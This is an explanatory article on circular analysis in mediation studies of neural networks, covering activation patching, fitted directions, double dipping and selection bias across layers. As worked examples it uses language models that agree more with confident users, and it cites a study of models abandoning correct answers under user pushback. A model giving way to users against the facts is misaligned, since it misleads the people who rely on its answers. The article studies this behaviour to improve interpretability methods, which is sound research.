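# Circularity in mediation analyses of neural networks: held-out data, cross-fitting and pre-registration

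## What a mediation analysis of a neural network measures

Mediation analysis is the study of how a cause produces its effect. If a drug helps patients recover, for example, a researcher may want to know how much of the benefit comes from the drug itself and how much comes from something the drug sets off, such as a change in what else the patients take. That intermediate factor is called the mediator. Epidemiologists and psychologists have used the method for decades, and since 2020 researchers have also applied it to the insides of neural networks. In these studies, the cause is a change in the text a language model receives, the effect is a change in the model's answer, and the mediator is a quantity the network computes along the way.

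An analyst needs data both to find a candidate mediator and to test it. If she uses the same data for both, she can measure an indirect (mediated) effect where none exists, an error that brain-imaging researchers call double dipping or circular analysis. The usual remedies are to keep separate data for the test, to rotate which data are used for finding and which for testing (cross-fitting), and to write down the analysis before seeing the test data (pre-registration). All three help protect the estimate of the indirect effect from this error.

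### Activations, directions and probes

Most language models are transformers, which split a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, the network computes a vector of numbers called an activation. In Llama-2-7B, a fairly small model from Meta, this vector has 4,096 entries. The layers share a running total, the residual stream, which *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) describes as the sum of the original token's vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer takes this total as input and adds its own output to it, so an early layer's output stays available to later layers unless one of them overwrites it.

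A direction is a unit vector v in the space of activations. The coordinate of an activation h along v is z = v·h, the sum of the products of their matching entries. Proposing a direction as a mediator means claiming that this number carries the information of interest. A neuron is the special case in which v has a 1 in one place and 0 everywhere else. An analyst can go through the neurons one by one, but Mueller and colleagues point out that nobody can search all directions, because there are infinitely many. The analyst therefore has to fit a direction to data.

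Suppose an analyst suspects that a model agrees more readily with people who sound sure of themselves. She collects 100 factual claims, five on each of 20 subjects, and words each claim twice, once confidently ("I'm certain that the Danube flows through Sofia") and once hesitantly ("I have a vague idea that the Danube flows through Sofia"). Each of the resulting 200 prompts ends by asking the model to agree or disagree. The model agrees with 70% of the confident prompts and 40% of the hesitant ones. The analyst wants to know whether some direction carries the effect of confidence on agreement.

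The simplest candidate for the direction v is the difference in means. She averages the activations over the 100 confident prompts, subtracts the average over the 100 hesitant ones, and divides the result by its length to get v. She could instead train a linear probe, a classifier that learns a weight for each entry of the activation so that the weighted sum predicts the label "confident" or "hesitant". The probe's weights, rescaled to length one, also give a direction, which may differ from v.

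The AUROC measures how well a direction separates the two classes. It is the chance that a randomly chosen confident prompt has a higher z than a randomly chosen hesitant one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. It is computed only from activations and labels, so a high AUROC doesn't show that the direction affects the model's agreement. For example, in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (Zhang, Bietti and colleagues, 2026), removing the component whose output best revealed a galaxy's spatial extent negligibly changed the predictions of a model that estimates the distances of galaxies.

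Each of the 200 prompts is an item, but they are not 200 independent pieces of evidence. Two wordings share each claim and five claims share each subject, so a model that has learned a lot about rivers will behave similarly on all the river prompts. Items with a common source form an item family, and here there are 20 families of ten. In the real experiment closest to this invented one, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, asked models 568 trivia questions and had a simulated user object to the answers in four ways. They looked for a direction that separates the exchanges in which the model abandons a correct answer from those in which it keeps it. The items in that experiment are also grouped, with the exchanges about one question forming a family.

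### Total, direct and indirect effects

Let X be the wording of the prompt, 1 for confident and 0 for hesitant. Write M(x) for the value of the mediator when the wording is x, and Y(x, m) for the behaviour when the wording is x and the mediator has the value m. In the example M is the coordinate z at a chosen layer and token, and Y is 1 if the model agrees and 0 if it does not. With E for the average over items, the effects are:

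- total effect: TE = E[Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))]
- natural direct effect: NDE = E[Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))]
- natural indirect effect: NIE = E[Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))]

Judea Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) is usually credited with defining natural direct and indirect effects, but the definition of the direct effect is older. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) traces it to a 1992 paper by Robins and Greenland, who called the effect "pure". Pearl kept the definition and renamed the effect "natural". In his example, a drug gives some patients a headache, they take aspirin for it, and the aspirin affects the disease. To measure the indirect effect, one withholds the drug and gives each patient as much aspirin as they would have taken on the drug. Any change in their condition must then come from the aspirin the drug would have led them to take.

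In the example, the hesitant prompt stands for the untreated patient and z for the aspirin. Two wordings and two sources for z make four possible runs, and suppose the model agrees at these rates:

| | z from the hesitant run | z from the confident run |
|---|---|---|
| Hesitant wording | 40% | 52% |
| Confident wording | 55% | 70% |

The total effect is 70 − 40 = 30 percentage points. The direct effect is 55 − 40 = 15 points and the indirect effect is 52 − 40 = 12 points, which add up to 27. Pearl shows that direct and indirect effects sum to the total in linear systems, but a neural network is not linear, so they need not do so here. The total always equals the direct effect plus the effect of the mediator measured under the *confident* wording, which is 70 − 55 = 15 points.

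The literature does not agree on what to call these two indirect effects, 12 points and 15. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) calls the 15 the "natural" indirect effect and Pearl's 12 the "pure" one. The two quantities can rank a model's components very differently. The paper used each to rank the attention heads of GPT-2 models (the components that move information between token positions). The correlation between the rankings was 0.996 on sentence pairs that differ in a single word, but only 0.15 on one task with less similar pairs. Here "indirect effect" has Pearl's meaning.

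The "direct" effect includes every route from wording to agreement that doesn't pass through the chosen coordinate at the chosen place. If the network stores the speaker's confidence in two directions and the analyst has found only one, any effect that passes through the other counts as direct.

### Why a network can be rerun and a patient cannot

In a study of people, we can observe only two of the four cells in the table, hesitant wording with its own z and confident wording with its own z. The other two require a person's outcome under one treatment with the mediator value that the same person would have had under the other. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, call this quantity unobservable by definition. Pearl, citing Robins and Greenland, explains that randomising does not help because you can learn how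 much aspirin an untreated patient would take under treatment only by treating him, and then he is no longer untreated.

An analyst can rerun a network from the same starting state. She runs the hesitant prompt and the confident version, recording z and the answer each time. She then reruns the hesitant prompt, replaces z at the chosen layer with its value from the confident run, and lets the remaining layers finish the computation. This gives her the counterfactual answer directly, without estimation. Subtracting the original answer to the hesitant prompt from it gives the indirect effect for that item.

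Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied this reasoning to language models by studying gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gives "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the probabilities are 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. They defined the total effect as the relative change in this ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To measure the indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set a neuron to the value it takes when the prompt has "man". They did the same with attention heads on sentences with ambiguous pronouns, and in GPT-2 small, changing 10 of the 144 heads matched the effect of changing all of them.

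The technique is now usually called activation patching. *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (Modica, Landin and colleagues, 2026) describes a common variant for questions about facts, which uses three runs: a clean run, a run with random noise added to the tokens that name the subject, and a noisy run with one component restored to its clean value. The indirect effect is how much restoring that component raises the probability of the right answer. This variant compares an input with a damaged copy of itself rather than with a second meaningful input.

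These measurements assume that rerunning the model without changing anything gives the same result. If the model picks its words at random, the analyst must average over many answers or work with the probabilities directly. Even without randomness, differences in arithmetic can change the output. Aamir and Bin Adil compared full-precision runs with runs in two lower-precision number formats and found that only 88.4% and 89.6% of their behaviour labels stayed the same. Two software packages running the same weights also produced different continuations often enough that Aamir and Bin Adil used the same package for both arms of each causal comparison.

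### Three ways to change an activation

An interchange replaces z with its value from another run. Analysts also use ablation, which removes the component along v, and steering, which adds a multiple α of v. Suppose a confident prompt produces the activation h = (5, 0) and the direction is v = (0.6, 0.8), so z = 3. Suppose the hesitant version of the same prompt gives z = −1.

| Operation | Formula | New activation | New z | What the analyst wants to know |
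|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | h' = h − (v·h)v | (3.2, −2.4) | 0 | Does the behaviour survive without this component? |
| Interchange | h' = h + (z_donor − z_recipient)v | (2.6, −3.2) | −1 | How does behaviour change if only this coordinate comes from the other wording? |
| Steering, α = 2 | h' = h + αv | (6.2, 1.6) | 5 | Is a push along v enough to produce the behaviour? |

All three interventions leave the component of h orthogonal to v unchanged. Only the interchange gives the effects Pearl defines, because only it sets the mediator to a value that the other input produces. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) applies this formula to Llama-2-7B, moving the birth-year coordinate from one person's name to another's and checking whether the predicted decade changes to match. The toy row puts a hesitant value into a confident run, which corresponds to the lower left cell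 of the agreement table. Pearl's indirect effect requires putting a confident value into a hesitant run instead.

Ablation sets z to zero whatever the wording. If the analyst ablates v in both versions of each prompt and the gap in agreement shrinks from 30 points to 10, the remaining 10 points are what Pearl calls a controlled direct effect, the influence of the wording with the mediator fixed at one value for every prompt. In a nonlinear system, subtracting this effect from the original gap does not give the natural indirect effect, so the 20-point difference is not the mediated share. Zero may also be an unusual value for z. If z runs from 38 on hesitant prompts to 42 on confident ones, zero is far outside the range the later layers normally receive, and the model's behaviour may change for that reason alone. Mueller and colleagues consider it more principled to substitute the average,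 here 40, which removes the difference between prompts and keeps z at its typical level. Ablation can still test whether the model can do without the direction, and it does not require matched pairs.

*From Behavior to Mechanism*, a 2026 study of how models switch between modes of response, uses both steering and ablation. It treats successful steering as evidence that a direction is sufficient for a behaviour, and uses ablation to test whether the direction is necessary. A direction can pass one test and fail the other. Strong enough steering may produce agreement through a mechanism that the model never uses on ordinary prompts, and a model with two copies of the same information can lose one without any visible change.

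### Mediation by regression

Long before anyone could rerun a network, social scientists estimated indirect effects from observed data alone, mostly with a method that Baron and Kenny popularised in 1986. Their article has nearly 125,000 citations, by the count in *Practical challenges in mediation analysis*. The method fits two linear equations:

M = i₁ + aX + error

Y = i₂ + c′X + bM + error

The coefficient a is the effect of the input X on the mediator z. The coefficient b is the association between the mediator and behaviour among items with the same X, and the product ab is the estimated indirect effect. An analyst with stored activations can compute this product in seconds, without running the model or intervening on it, by regressing z on the wording to get a, regressing agreement on z and the wording to get b, and multiplying the two.

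The product is a causal quantity only if both equations are correct and the effect of M on Y is the same for both values of X, as the supplement to *Power and sample size calculations for causal mediation analysis* (2026) explains. Imai and colleagues add the condition that fails most often, which is that even when the input is randomised, the *mediator* must also be as good as random given the input and the background variables. They discuss an experiment in which 136 students watched one of two news reports on a Ku Klux Klan rally, framed either as a matter of free speech or as a threat to public order. The experimenters could randomise which report each student watched but not the mediator, the students' attitudes to public order, and a student's political ideology may shape both those attitudes and tolerance for the rally.

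Activations have the same problem, and a little algebra shows how badly the regression can go wrong. Suppose z depends on the wording and also on u, the model's familiarity with the subject of the claim: z = aX + u. Suppose agreement, on some continuous scale, depends on the wording and on familiarity, but through other parts of the activation, so that no later layer makes any use of z: Y = dX + u. Since u = z − aX, we can rewrite this as

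Y = (d − a)X + z.

The regression fits perfectly with b = 1 and gives an indirect effect of a × 1 = a. An interchange along v gives zero, which is correct because nothing downstream depends on z. Using more prompts would not correct the regression's error, and neither does having the analyst set the wording. This error is the main reason to prefer interventional mediation, where one changes M and reruns the model, wherever the model can be modified this way.

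### From raw activations to a reported effect

Because she can intervene on the network, the analyst with the 200 prompts does not have to guess at the missing cells. She still has to choose the direction, where to look for it and how to score the result, and she must settle all of the following before she can report a number.

- Which prompts to use, and which to drop. Aamir and Bin Adil kept only the questions that a model answered correctly at first, since it cannot abandon an answer it never gave. Closely matched pairs, as Mueller and colleagues note, isolate one contrast precisely and miss whatever matters to the task but does not differ between the two versions.
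- The token position. She could take the activation at the word "certain", at the end of the claim, or at the last token before the answer. Vig and colleagues changed neurons at the profession word; Emneby and colleagues worked at the last token of the person's name.
- The layer, and whether to intervene there or everywhere. Emneby and colleagues settled on layer 8 after comparing the effects of intervention across layers. *From Behavior to Mechanism* reports a direction from layer 40 and its removal at all 80 layers, because later layers can write the component back after a single removal.
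- How to fit the direction. On the birth-year task, an ordinary least-squares probe predicted the year with a mean squared error of 0.067 on its own fitting data, against 0.251 for ridge regression, which penalises large weights. Yet interchange along the least-squares direction did no better than leaving the model alone, while the ridge direction roughly halved the error in the predicted decade. Ridge is not always the safer choice: in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, two halves of the data gave difference-in-means directions with a cosine similarity of 0.82 (1 would mean identical) and ridge directions with only 0.29.
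- The behaviour metric. Agreement can be a yes-or-no label, a probability, or the difference between the model's raw scores for "agree" and "disagree". *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) relies on such a score difference but also tracks the rank of the new answer, since the difference can move merely because the old answer lost ground. An analyst must also decide what to do with replies that neither agree nor disagree; in the trivia experiment, counting withdrawn answers together with wrong ones could reverse the sign of a comparison.
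- The dose. A fixed α produced effects of very different sizes from one probe to the next in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), where the remedy was to calibrate it separately for each combination of probe, model, dataset and layer. With a difference in means there is a natural candidate, the length of the difference before rescaling. On the prompts that supplied the direction, steering by that amount moves z exactly as far as interchange does on average.

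## How a direction tested on its own data can seem to mediate behaviour

Part of any difference in means comes from chance features of the prompts the analyst collected. If she tests the direction on those same prompts, these chance features count as evidence for it. On other prompts, interchange may move z much less, or not at all. Neuroscientists ran into this problem first, when analysing brain scans.

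### Double dipping in brain imaging

A functional MRI scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, often more than 100,000, and records a signal related to blood oxygen in each. Researchers usually select the voxels that respond to whatever they are studying and analyse only those. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) define double dipping as using the same data set both to select and to analyse what was selected. They write that this distorts estimates and invalidates tests whenever the test statistic depends on the selection criterion under the null hypothesis, which assumes that the effect does not exist.

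The condition about independence matters because reusing data is often harmless. Suppose the analyst with the 200 prompts ignores their labels and takes the direction along which the activations vary most. If the wording makes no difference to the activations, the labels "confident" and "hesitant" are effectively random with respect to that direction, and the gap between the two groups along it differs from zero only by chance. She can therefore use all 200 prompts both to find the direction and to measure the gap. She cannot do this with the difference in means, because she computed that direction from the same gap she now wants to measure.

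It can be hard to tell whether a selection is independent of the test that follows it. Kriegeskorte and colleagues discuss a researcher who selects voxels with a high total response to stimuli A and B, and then tests the difference between A and B. This selection can bias the test, even though the sum and the difference look unrelated. If the experiment has fewer trials of B, the estimate for B is noisier, so the selected voxels tend to be ones where noise raised that estimate, and the test is biased towards B. They hold the researcher responsible for demonstrating independence.

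A mild form of the problem arises when estimating a population's variance from a sample. The sample mean minimises the squared deviations within that sample, so averaging the squared deviations around it gives an estimate that is too small on average. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects this bias exactly. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, describe a case with no such simple fix. Researchers find that a manipulation has no overall effect on the firing of some neurons, so they group the neurons by their activity before the manipulation and find that the groups respond differently. A neuron that happened to be less active at the first measurement will tend to be more active at the second even without the manipulation, so the grouping alone can produce this result.

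Kriegeskorte and colleagues reviewed all 134 functional MRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They found at least one non-independent, or circular, analysis in 57 of them (42%), and another 20 gave too little detail to judge. They did not conclude that the main claims of those 57 papers were wrong, since the distorted result may have been incidental or the distortion small. They ran two demonstrations to show how large the distortion can get.

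In one brain-imaging example, people looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers trained a classifier on the odd scanning runs and tested it on the even ones, but they had already used all the runs to select voxels that differed between any two conditions. The classifier recovered both the category of the object and the judgement task with over 90% accuracy, and it did equally well when they replaced the brain data with Gaussian random numbers. When they selected voxels without using the test runs, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real data, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, but accuracy for the category dropped only to about 75% and remained significant, so the circular analysis had given similar accuracy for a real effect and a spurious one.

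In the other demonstration, the researchers simulated a truly active brain region of 100 voxels that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to C and D. They located the region with a properly corrected search for voxels where A exceeded D. The search found the right place, but noise affected which voxels at the edge were included, and voxels whose noise raised their response to A were more likely to be selected. When the researchers compared A with B in the selected voxels, 20 of 100 simulations gave a significant difference at the 0.05 level, even though the true difference was zero. A valid test would give about five.

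Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, asked the researchers behind 55 articles how they had obtained their correlations between brain activity and personality. All 45 studies that chose voxels by their activity measured the correlation on the same data they had used to choose them, and 28 of these had chosen the voxels by that same correlation. Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were grossly inflated but mainly blamed small samples combined with strict significance thresholds. Sample size also matters a great deal for directions in a network.

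### A gap of nine standard deviations from pure noise

Suppose a layer's activations have d = 4,096 entries, the width of Llama-2-7B, and are unrelated to the labels. Each entry is independent noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An analyst computes the difference in means, D, between two classes with n = 100 prompts each.

An average of 100 such entries has variance 1/100. Each entry of D is the difference of two averages, so its variance is 2/100 = 0.02. The squared length of D is the sum of 4,096 squared entries, each 0.02 on average, which gives

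|D|² ≈ 2d/n = 2 × 4,096 / 100 ≈ 81.9, so |D| ≈ √(2d/n) ≈ 9.05.

Now she sets v = D/|D| and measures the gap between the classes along v. The gap is v·D, which equals |D|, about 9. Within each class, z still has a standard deviation of about 1, so her two classes of noise are about nine standard deviations apart, and the AUROC is 1.0 to many decimal places.

This happens because every prompt helped to build the direction it is scored on. A prompt's activation h enters its own class average with a weight of 1/100, so D contains h/100, and the dot product of h with this term is |h|²/100, or about 41. Dividing by the length of D gives a shift of 4.5 towards the prompt's own class, and the shifts for the two classes add up to the whole gap. A new prompt contributed nothing to D, so its score has no such shift. Over 100 new prompts per class, the gap along v is zero, give or take 0.14, and the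 expected AUROC is 0.5.

A trained probe has the same problem when it is tested on its training data. Kriegeskorte and colleagues point out that a flat boundary can separate n points in n − 1 dimensions into any two groups, provided the points don't all lie on one hyperplane. Two hundred prompts in 4,096 dimensions are far below that limit, so an unrestricted linear probe can fit any two-class labels, even ones assigned by coin toss.

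Real activations have more structure than this, because their entries vary together and a few axes carry much of the variance. The formula still holds approximately if d is replaced by an effective dimension, which is the squared sum of the variances along the principal axes divided by the sum of the squared variances. With an effective dimension of only 50, the false gap for 100 prompts per class is √(2 × 50/100) = 1 standard deviation, and the AUROC is about 0.76. This is more dangerous than an AUROC of 1.0 because it would not look suspicious.

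The estimate is inflated even when the classes really differ. Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity*, derive the general rule, for patterns of brain activity, that the expected squared distance between two measured averages is the true squared distance plus the variance of the noise. Suppose the true class means lie 3 standard deviations apart. The analyst then measures a gap of √(9 + 81.9) ≈ 9.5 on her own prompts, only slightly more than the 9.0 she would measure if the classes did not differ. On new prompts her direction gives a gap of about 9/9.5 ≈ 0.9, less than a third of the true separation, because most of v is noise. Testing on new prompts gives an unbiased estimate of how well v separates the classes, but v may be a poor estimate of the true direction.

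Diedrichsen and colleagues remove the bias by computing D separately in two halves of the data and using the product D₁·D₂ in place of |D|², so that noise is never multiplied by itself. In the pure-noise example this gives 0, give or take about 2.6, whereas the ordinary estimate is 81.9. The variance is higher, though, and with two halves and no true difference it is twice that of the biased estimate. *Improved cross-validated distances for multivariate pattern analysis* (2026) notes that this method makes the Euclidean distance unbiased but cannot remove the noise bias from a correlation-based distance in the same way.

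Some current studies of language models measure the gap between classes on the same data used to fit the direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) projects activations onto a difference-in-means direction computed from those same activations, then measures how far apart the two classes are relative to their spread. It finds that steering is more successful when this separation is larger. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) uses the same index. On pure noise with 100 examples per class, the index would be about 9, so a high value is not evidence that the direction represents anything. But the studies use the index to predict how well steering will work, and the bias does less harm to such comparisons. Diedrichsen and colleagues observe that when noise adds the same amount to every distance, correlations between distances are unaffected. The bias can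 distort comparisons when the amount differs, for instance because one behaviour has fewer examples or one layer has a higher effective dimension.

### From a false gap to a false mediator

A mediation claim requires both a gap in z and an effect of z on behaviour. To examine the second part, suppose wording has a stronger effect in the same 200 prompts. The model now agrees with 75 of the 100 confident prompts and 25 of the 100 hesitant ones, so the total effect is 50 percentage points. Altogether, the model agrees 100 times and disagrees 100 times.

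The analyst looks for a direction that drives agreement, so she takes the average activation where the model agreed minus the average where it disagreed. The activations at this layer and token are again pure noise, and the model computes its answer elsewhere. The gap between the classes is still 9.05, so the centred z averages +4.53 where the model agreed and −4.53 where it disagreed. She then estimates the indirect effect by regression, as the product ab.

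1. The effect of wording on z. Among the confident prompts, z averages 0.75 × 4.53 − 0.25 × 4.53 = 2.26. Among the hesitant ones it averages −2.26. So a = 4.53.
2. The variance of agreement among prompts with the same wording is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875.
3. The covariance of z and agreement among those prompts is 9.05 × 0.1875 = 1.70, and the variance of z is 81.9 × 0.1875 + 1 = 16.4. So b = 1.70/16.4 = 0.104.
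4. The indirect effect is ab = 4.53 × 0.104 = 0.47, or 47 of the 50 percentage points.

The regression attributes 94% of the effect to a noise direction and the remaining 3 points to all other routes through the network. The usual standard error would not reveal this mistake, because the coefficient b is more than 50 standard errors from zero.

If she keeps v and collects 200 new prompts, z is unrelated to the wording and to the answer. The estimate of a is then zero give or take 0.14, the estimate of b is zero give or take 0.03, and their product is typically within half a percentage point of zero.

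Adding more prompts helps, but slowly. In the table, only the number of prompts in each outcome class changes. The noise stays at 4,096 dimensions and the agreement rates stay at 75% and 25%.

| Prompts per class | False gap (standard deviations) | AUROC on the fitting data | Share of the effect falsely mediated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 22.6 | 1.00 | 99% |
| 100 | 9.05 | 1.00 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 2.9 | 0.98 | 61% |
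| 10,000 | 0.9 | 0.74 | 13% |

On new prompts, the last two columns would be 0.50 and 0% in every row. With 100 prompts per class and an effective dimension of 50, the false share is about 16%. The sample size in the top row is realistic. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) built its direction at each layer from 16 pairs of prompts. It avoided the problem by scoring the direction on four data sets that shared no prompts with the pairs, and by comparing it with random directions.

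In the earlier regression example, familiarity with the subject made a real association look causal. In this example, the association doesn't exist outside the 200 prompts. An interchange along v would reveal either error, even on the original prompts.

### What the search was allowed to see

The analyst fitted this direction to the model's answers. She could also have fitted it to the wording of the prompts, or searched for the direction that changes the answers most when she intervenes on it. The error is different in each case.

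If she fits the direction to the wording, she inflates a. In the noise example, z now differs by 9.05 between confident and hesitant prompts. The coefficient b compares prompts *with the same wording*, and the fit used no information about which of those the model agreed with, so b is still zero on average and a test of b is still valid. By the definition of Kriegeskorte and colleagues, this reuse of data is circular for a but not for b. The product is still distorted, because it multiplies b by the inflated a. With 200 prompts, chance alone gives b a standard error of 0.03, which becomes 28 percentage points in the product, in either direction. A small b that arises from some shared cause is magnified in the same way.

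An inflated a also distorts interchanges. On the fitting prompts, replacing a hesitant z with a confident one moves the activation by 9 units on average, but the average difference on new pairs is zero. The interchange is therefore closer to a steering experiment, with a large push along an arbitrary direction, than to a natural swap. If the later layers react to a push of that size, the analyst will record an indirect effect that the wording doesn't produce on other prompts.

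Fitting a direction to behaviour inflates b, as in the calculation above. The coefficient a then rises too, because the confident prompts contain more of the answers that defined the direction. The same bias can arise whenever researchers derive a direction from what the model did, for example by comparing exchanges where it gave in to a user with exchanges where it did not. Computing the indirect effect on exchanges that were not used in the fit avoids this.

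The most direct kind of circularity comes from optimising the intervention on the same prompts used to test it. Suppose a push of one unit along v changes the agreement score of prompt i by gᵢ·v, where the d = 4096 entries of each gᵢ are independent noise with standard deviation 1. Every prompt responds to pushes, but no direction has a consistent effect across prompts. The direction with the largest average effect on n = 100 prompts is the average of the gᵢ, rescaled to length one, and its average effect on those prompts is about √(d/n) = 6.4. On 100 new prompts, its average effect would be zero give or take 0.1, the same as for a direction chosen in advance.

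Learned-subspace methods search in this way. In distributed alignment search, the researcher proposes a simple algorithm that the network might be running and trains a map from the activations to the algorithm's variables. The map is adjusted until swapping a variable between two runs changes the network's answer as the algorithm predicts. The score is the share of swaps where the answer matches the prediction. In the original method, the map is linear, in effect a rotation of the activation space.

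In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, an arbitrarily flexible map can perfectly match any network that solves a task to any algorithm for that task. They describe the construction in the proof as a form of extreme overfitting, since it needs complete information about the network and its hidden states. They then trained such maps on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the algorithm had a single internal variable, which records the order of the names.

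With a non-linear map, the swaps succeeded 100% of the time on models whose weights were still random. Those models cannot do the task, so there was no mechanism to find. Linear maps scored nearly perfectly only on the fully trained model. One direction has far less freedom than a multi-layer map trained on a million interventions. Kriegeskorte and colleagues similarly argue that distortion in analyses of brain data grows with the number of parameters a researcher fits.

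Sutter and colleagues had measured these scores on held-out sentences, but the same names appeared in the training and test data. When they tested a random network with 410 million parameters on different names, they could no longer find an alignment. For the trained version, they still found a perfect alignment using the non-linear map and a reasonably good one using the linear map. Whether test data counts as new therefore depends on what its items share with the training data.

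### Noise in a deterministic network

A brain scanner gives a different reading every time, but a network with fixed weights computes the same activation for the same prompt, apart from small arithmetic differences. One might therefore object that the concern about noise applies only to scanners, since in a network there seems to be no measurement error to fit.

The randomness comes from the choice of prompts. The analyst wrote 100 claims and could have written others. Each claim has its own topic, length, names and grammar, which all affect the activation. In the calculations above, "noise" means everything that varies from prompt to prompt and is unrelated to the label. Rerunning the same 200 prompts will reproduce the nine-standard-deviation gap exactly, but that is no evidence that the gap would appear on new prompts.

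*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) formalises this by treating the network and a distribution of inputs together as the object of study, so that any finding about them is an estimate from a finite sample. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and found "active" voxels because they had not corrected for the number of tests. The paper repeats the exercise with a language model, BERT, whose weights are random. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, various components of the activations correlated with whether a review was positive, at the usual 0.05 level and deliberately without correction. The network was as deterministic as any other. (The error here is testing many things without allowing for it, which is related to circularity but would occur even if each test were valid by itself.)

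The objection does hold if the prompts are the whole population. An analyst who studies how a small network adds two numbers from 0 to 99 can run all 10,000 sums. The difference in means between even and odd totals, for example, then describes the network exactly on that task, because there are no other sums to generalise to. She still has to intervene to learn whether the direction affects the network's answers. Studies of how a model responds to confident people can rarely cover the whole population, because nobody can list all the ways of sounding confident.

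### When the ablation really worked

A researcher who removes a direction and sees the model stop agreeing may feel safe from the problem of circularity, because no statistical argument can change what she observed.

That is correct for her prompts. The optimised direction in the example above shifted the scores by 6.4 on average, and the swaps in the random Pythia models produced the predicted names. But this doesn't show that the same intervention will have the same effect on other prompts. If the search for the direction used the outcome of the intervention, the measured effect combines what is common to all prompts with what the search could exploit in these particular ones, so it overestimates the effect on others. Kriegeskorte and colleagues say the right test is to ask how often the whole procedure would find an effect this strong in data that contained only noise. The procedure includes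 every choice that the outcome influenced, including which layer to report.

The bias in the estimate depends on how directly the search for the direction used the outcome. The analyst fitted the noise direction to agreement without looking at the result of any ablation, so the bias is slight. Ablation removes about 21 of the roughly 4,096 units of squared length in each fitting prompt's activation, or half a percent, compared with 1 unit for a new prompt. If gradient descent tuned the direction to change the answers, the bias can account for the entire effect.

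*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) used 200 questions to find a direction meant to capture whether the model's answer is correct, then tested steering on 617 other questions. Changing the push along this direction from −5 to +5 moved the measured behaviour by 9.1 percentage points. The same change moved it by −0.8 points along a random direction and −0.3 along an orthogonal one, neither distinguishable from zero. The search could not have tailored the direction to the 617 test questions, so circularity does not explain the 9.1 points.

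By contrast, in *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), interchange along a direction for a cue in the prompt reproduced less than 0.1% of the effect of changing the cue itself. On the test items, none of 12 comparisons showed a reliable advantage for the cue direction over control directions built from shuffled labels or matched for covariance. Ablating the covariance-matched directions had, on average, a slightly larger effect than ablating the cue direction.

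## Choosing the layer, head or metric after seeing the results

Suppose the analyst fits her direction on the 200 prompts and scores it on 200 new ones, so that chance features of the fitting prompts no longer inflate the score. She doesn't know which layer carries the effect, so she does this at 30 layers and reports the layer with the highest score. That score is biased upward, even though each layer's score is unbiased on its own. Each score is the layer's true value plus random error from the new prompts, and a layer is more likely to score highest when its error is positive.

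### How far the best of many overstates

Let σ be the standard error of each score, the same for every layer, and suppose that no layer has any real signal. If the scores are independent and roughly normal, the highest of 30 lies about 2.0σ above the true value on average. The highest of 1,920 lies about 3.4σ above it. (Qwen2.5-14B, one of the models in the trivia experiment, has 1,920 attention heads.)

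When the two classes do not differ, an AUROC computed from n prompts per class has standard deviation σ = √((2n + 1)/(12n²)). This is 0.041 for 100 prompts per class and 0.092 for 20.

| Search | Expected best | Best AUROC, 100 prompts per class | Best AUROC, 20 prompts per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, chosen in advance | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 30 layers, correlation 0.9 | 0.65σ | 0.53 | 0.56 |
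| 30 layers, independent | 2.0σ | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| 1,920 heads, independent | 3.4σ | 0.64 | 0.82 |

The same arithmetic applies to an indirect effect. If its standard error is 3 percentage points at each of 30 independent layers, the largest of the 30 estimates will be about 6 points on average, even if the true effect is zero at every layer.

Selection bias grows much more slowly than the bias from fitting a direction. Doubling the number of heads from 1,920 to 3,840 adds only about 0.2σ, whereas a direction fitted to noise in 4,096 dimensions separated its own prompts by nine standard deviations. Selection bias becomes serious when the evaluation set is small (see the last column).

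The bias also depends on how close the candidates' true scores are. If one layer has a true AUROC of 0.90 and the others are at 0.50, that layer will almost always score highest, and its score will be nearly unbiased. If all 30 layers have a true AUROC of 0.70, the highest score will be about 0.775 with 100 prompts per class, and chance will determine which layer gets it. The analyst would then be right that the direction separates the classes but would overstate how well, and she would have no grounds for locating the effect at layer 17.

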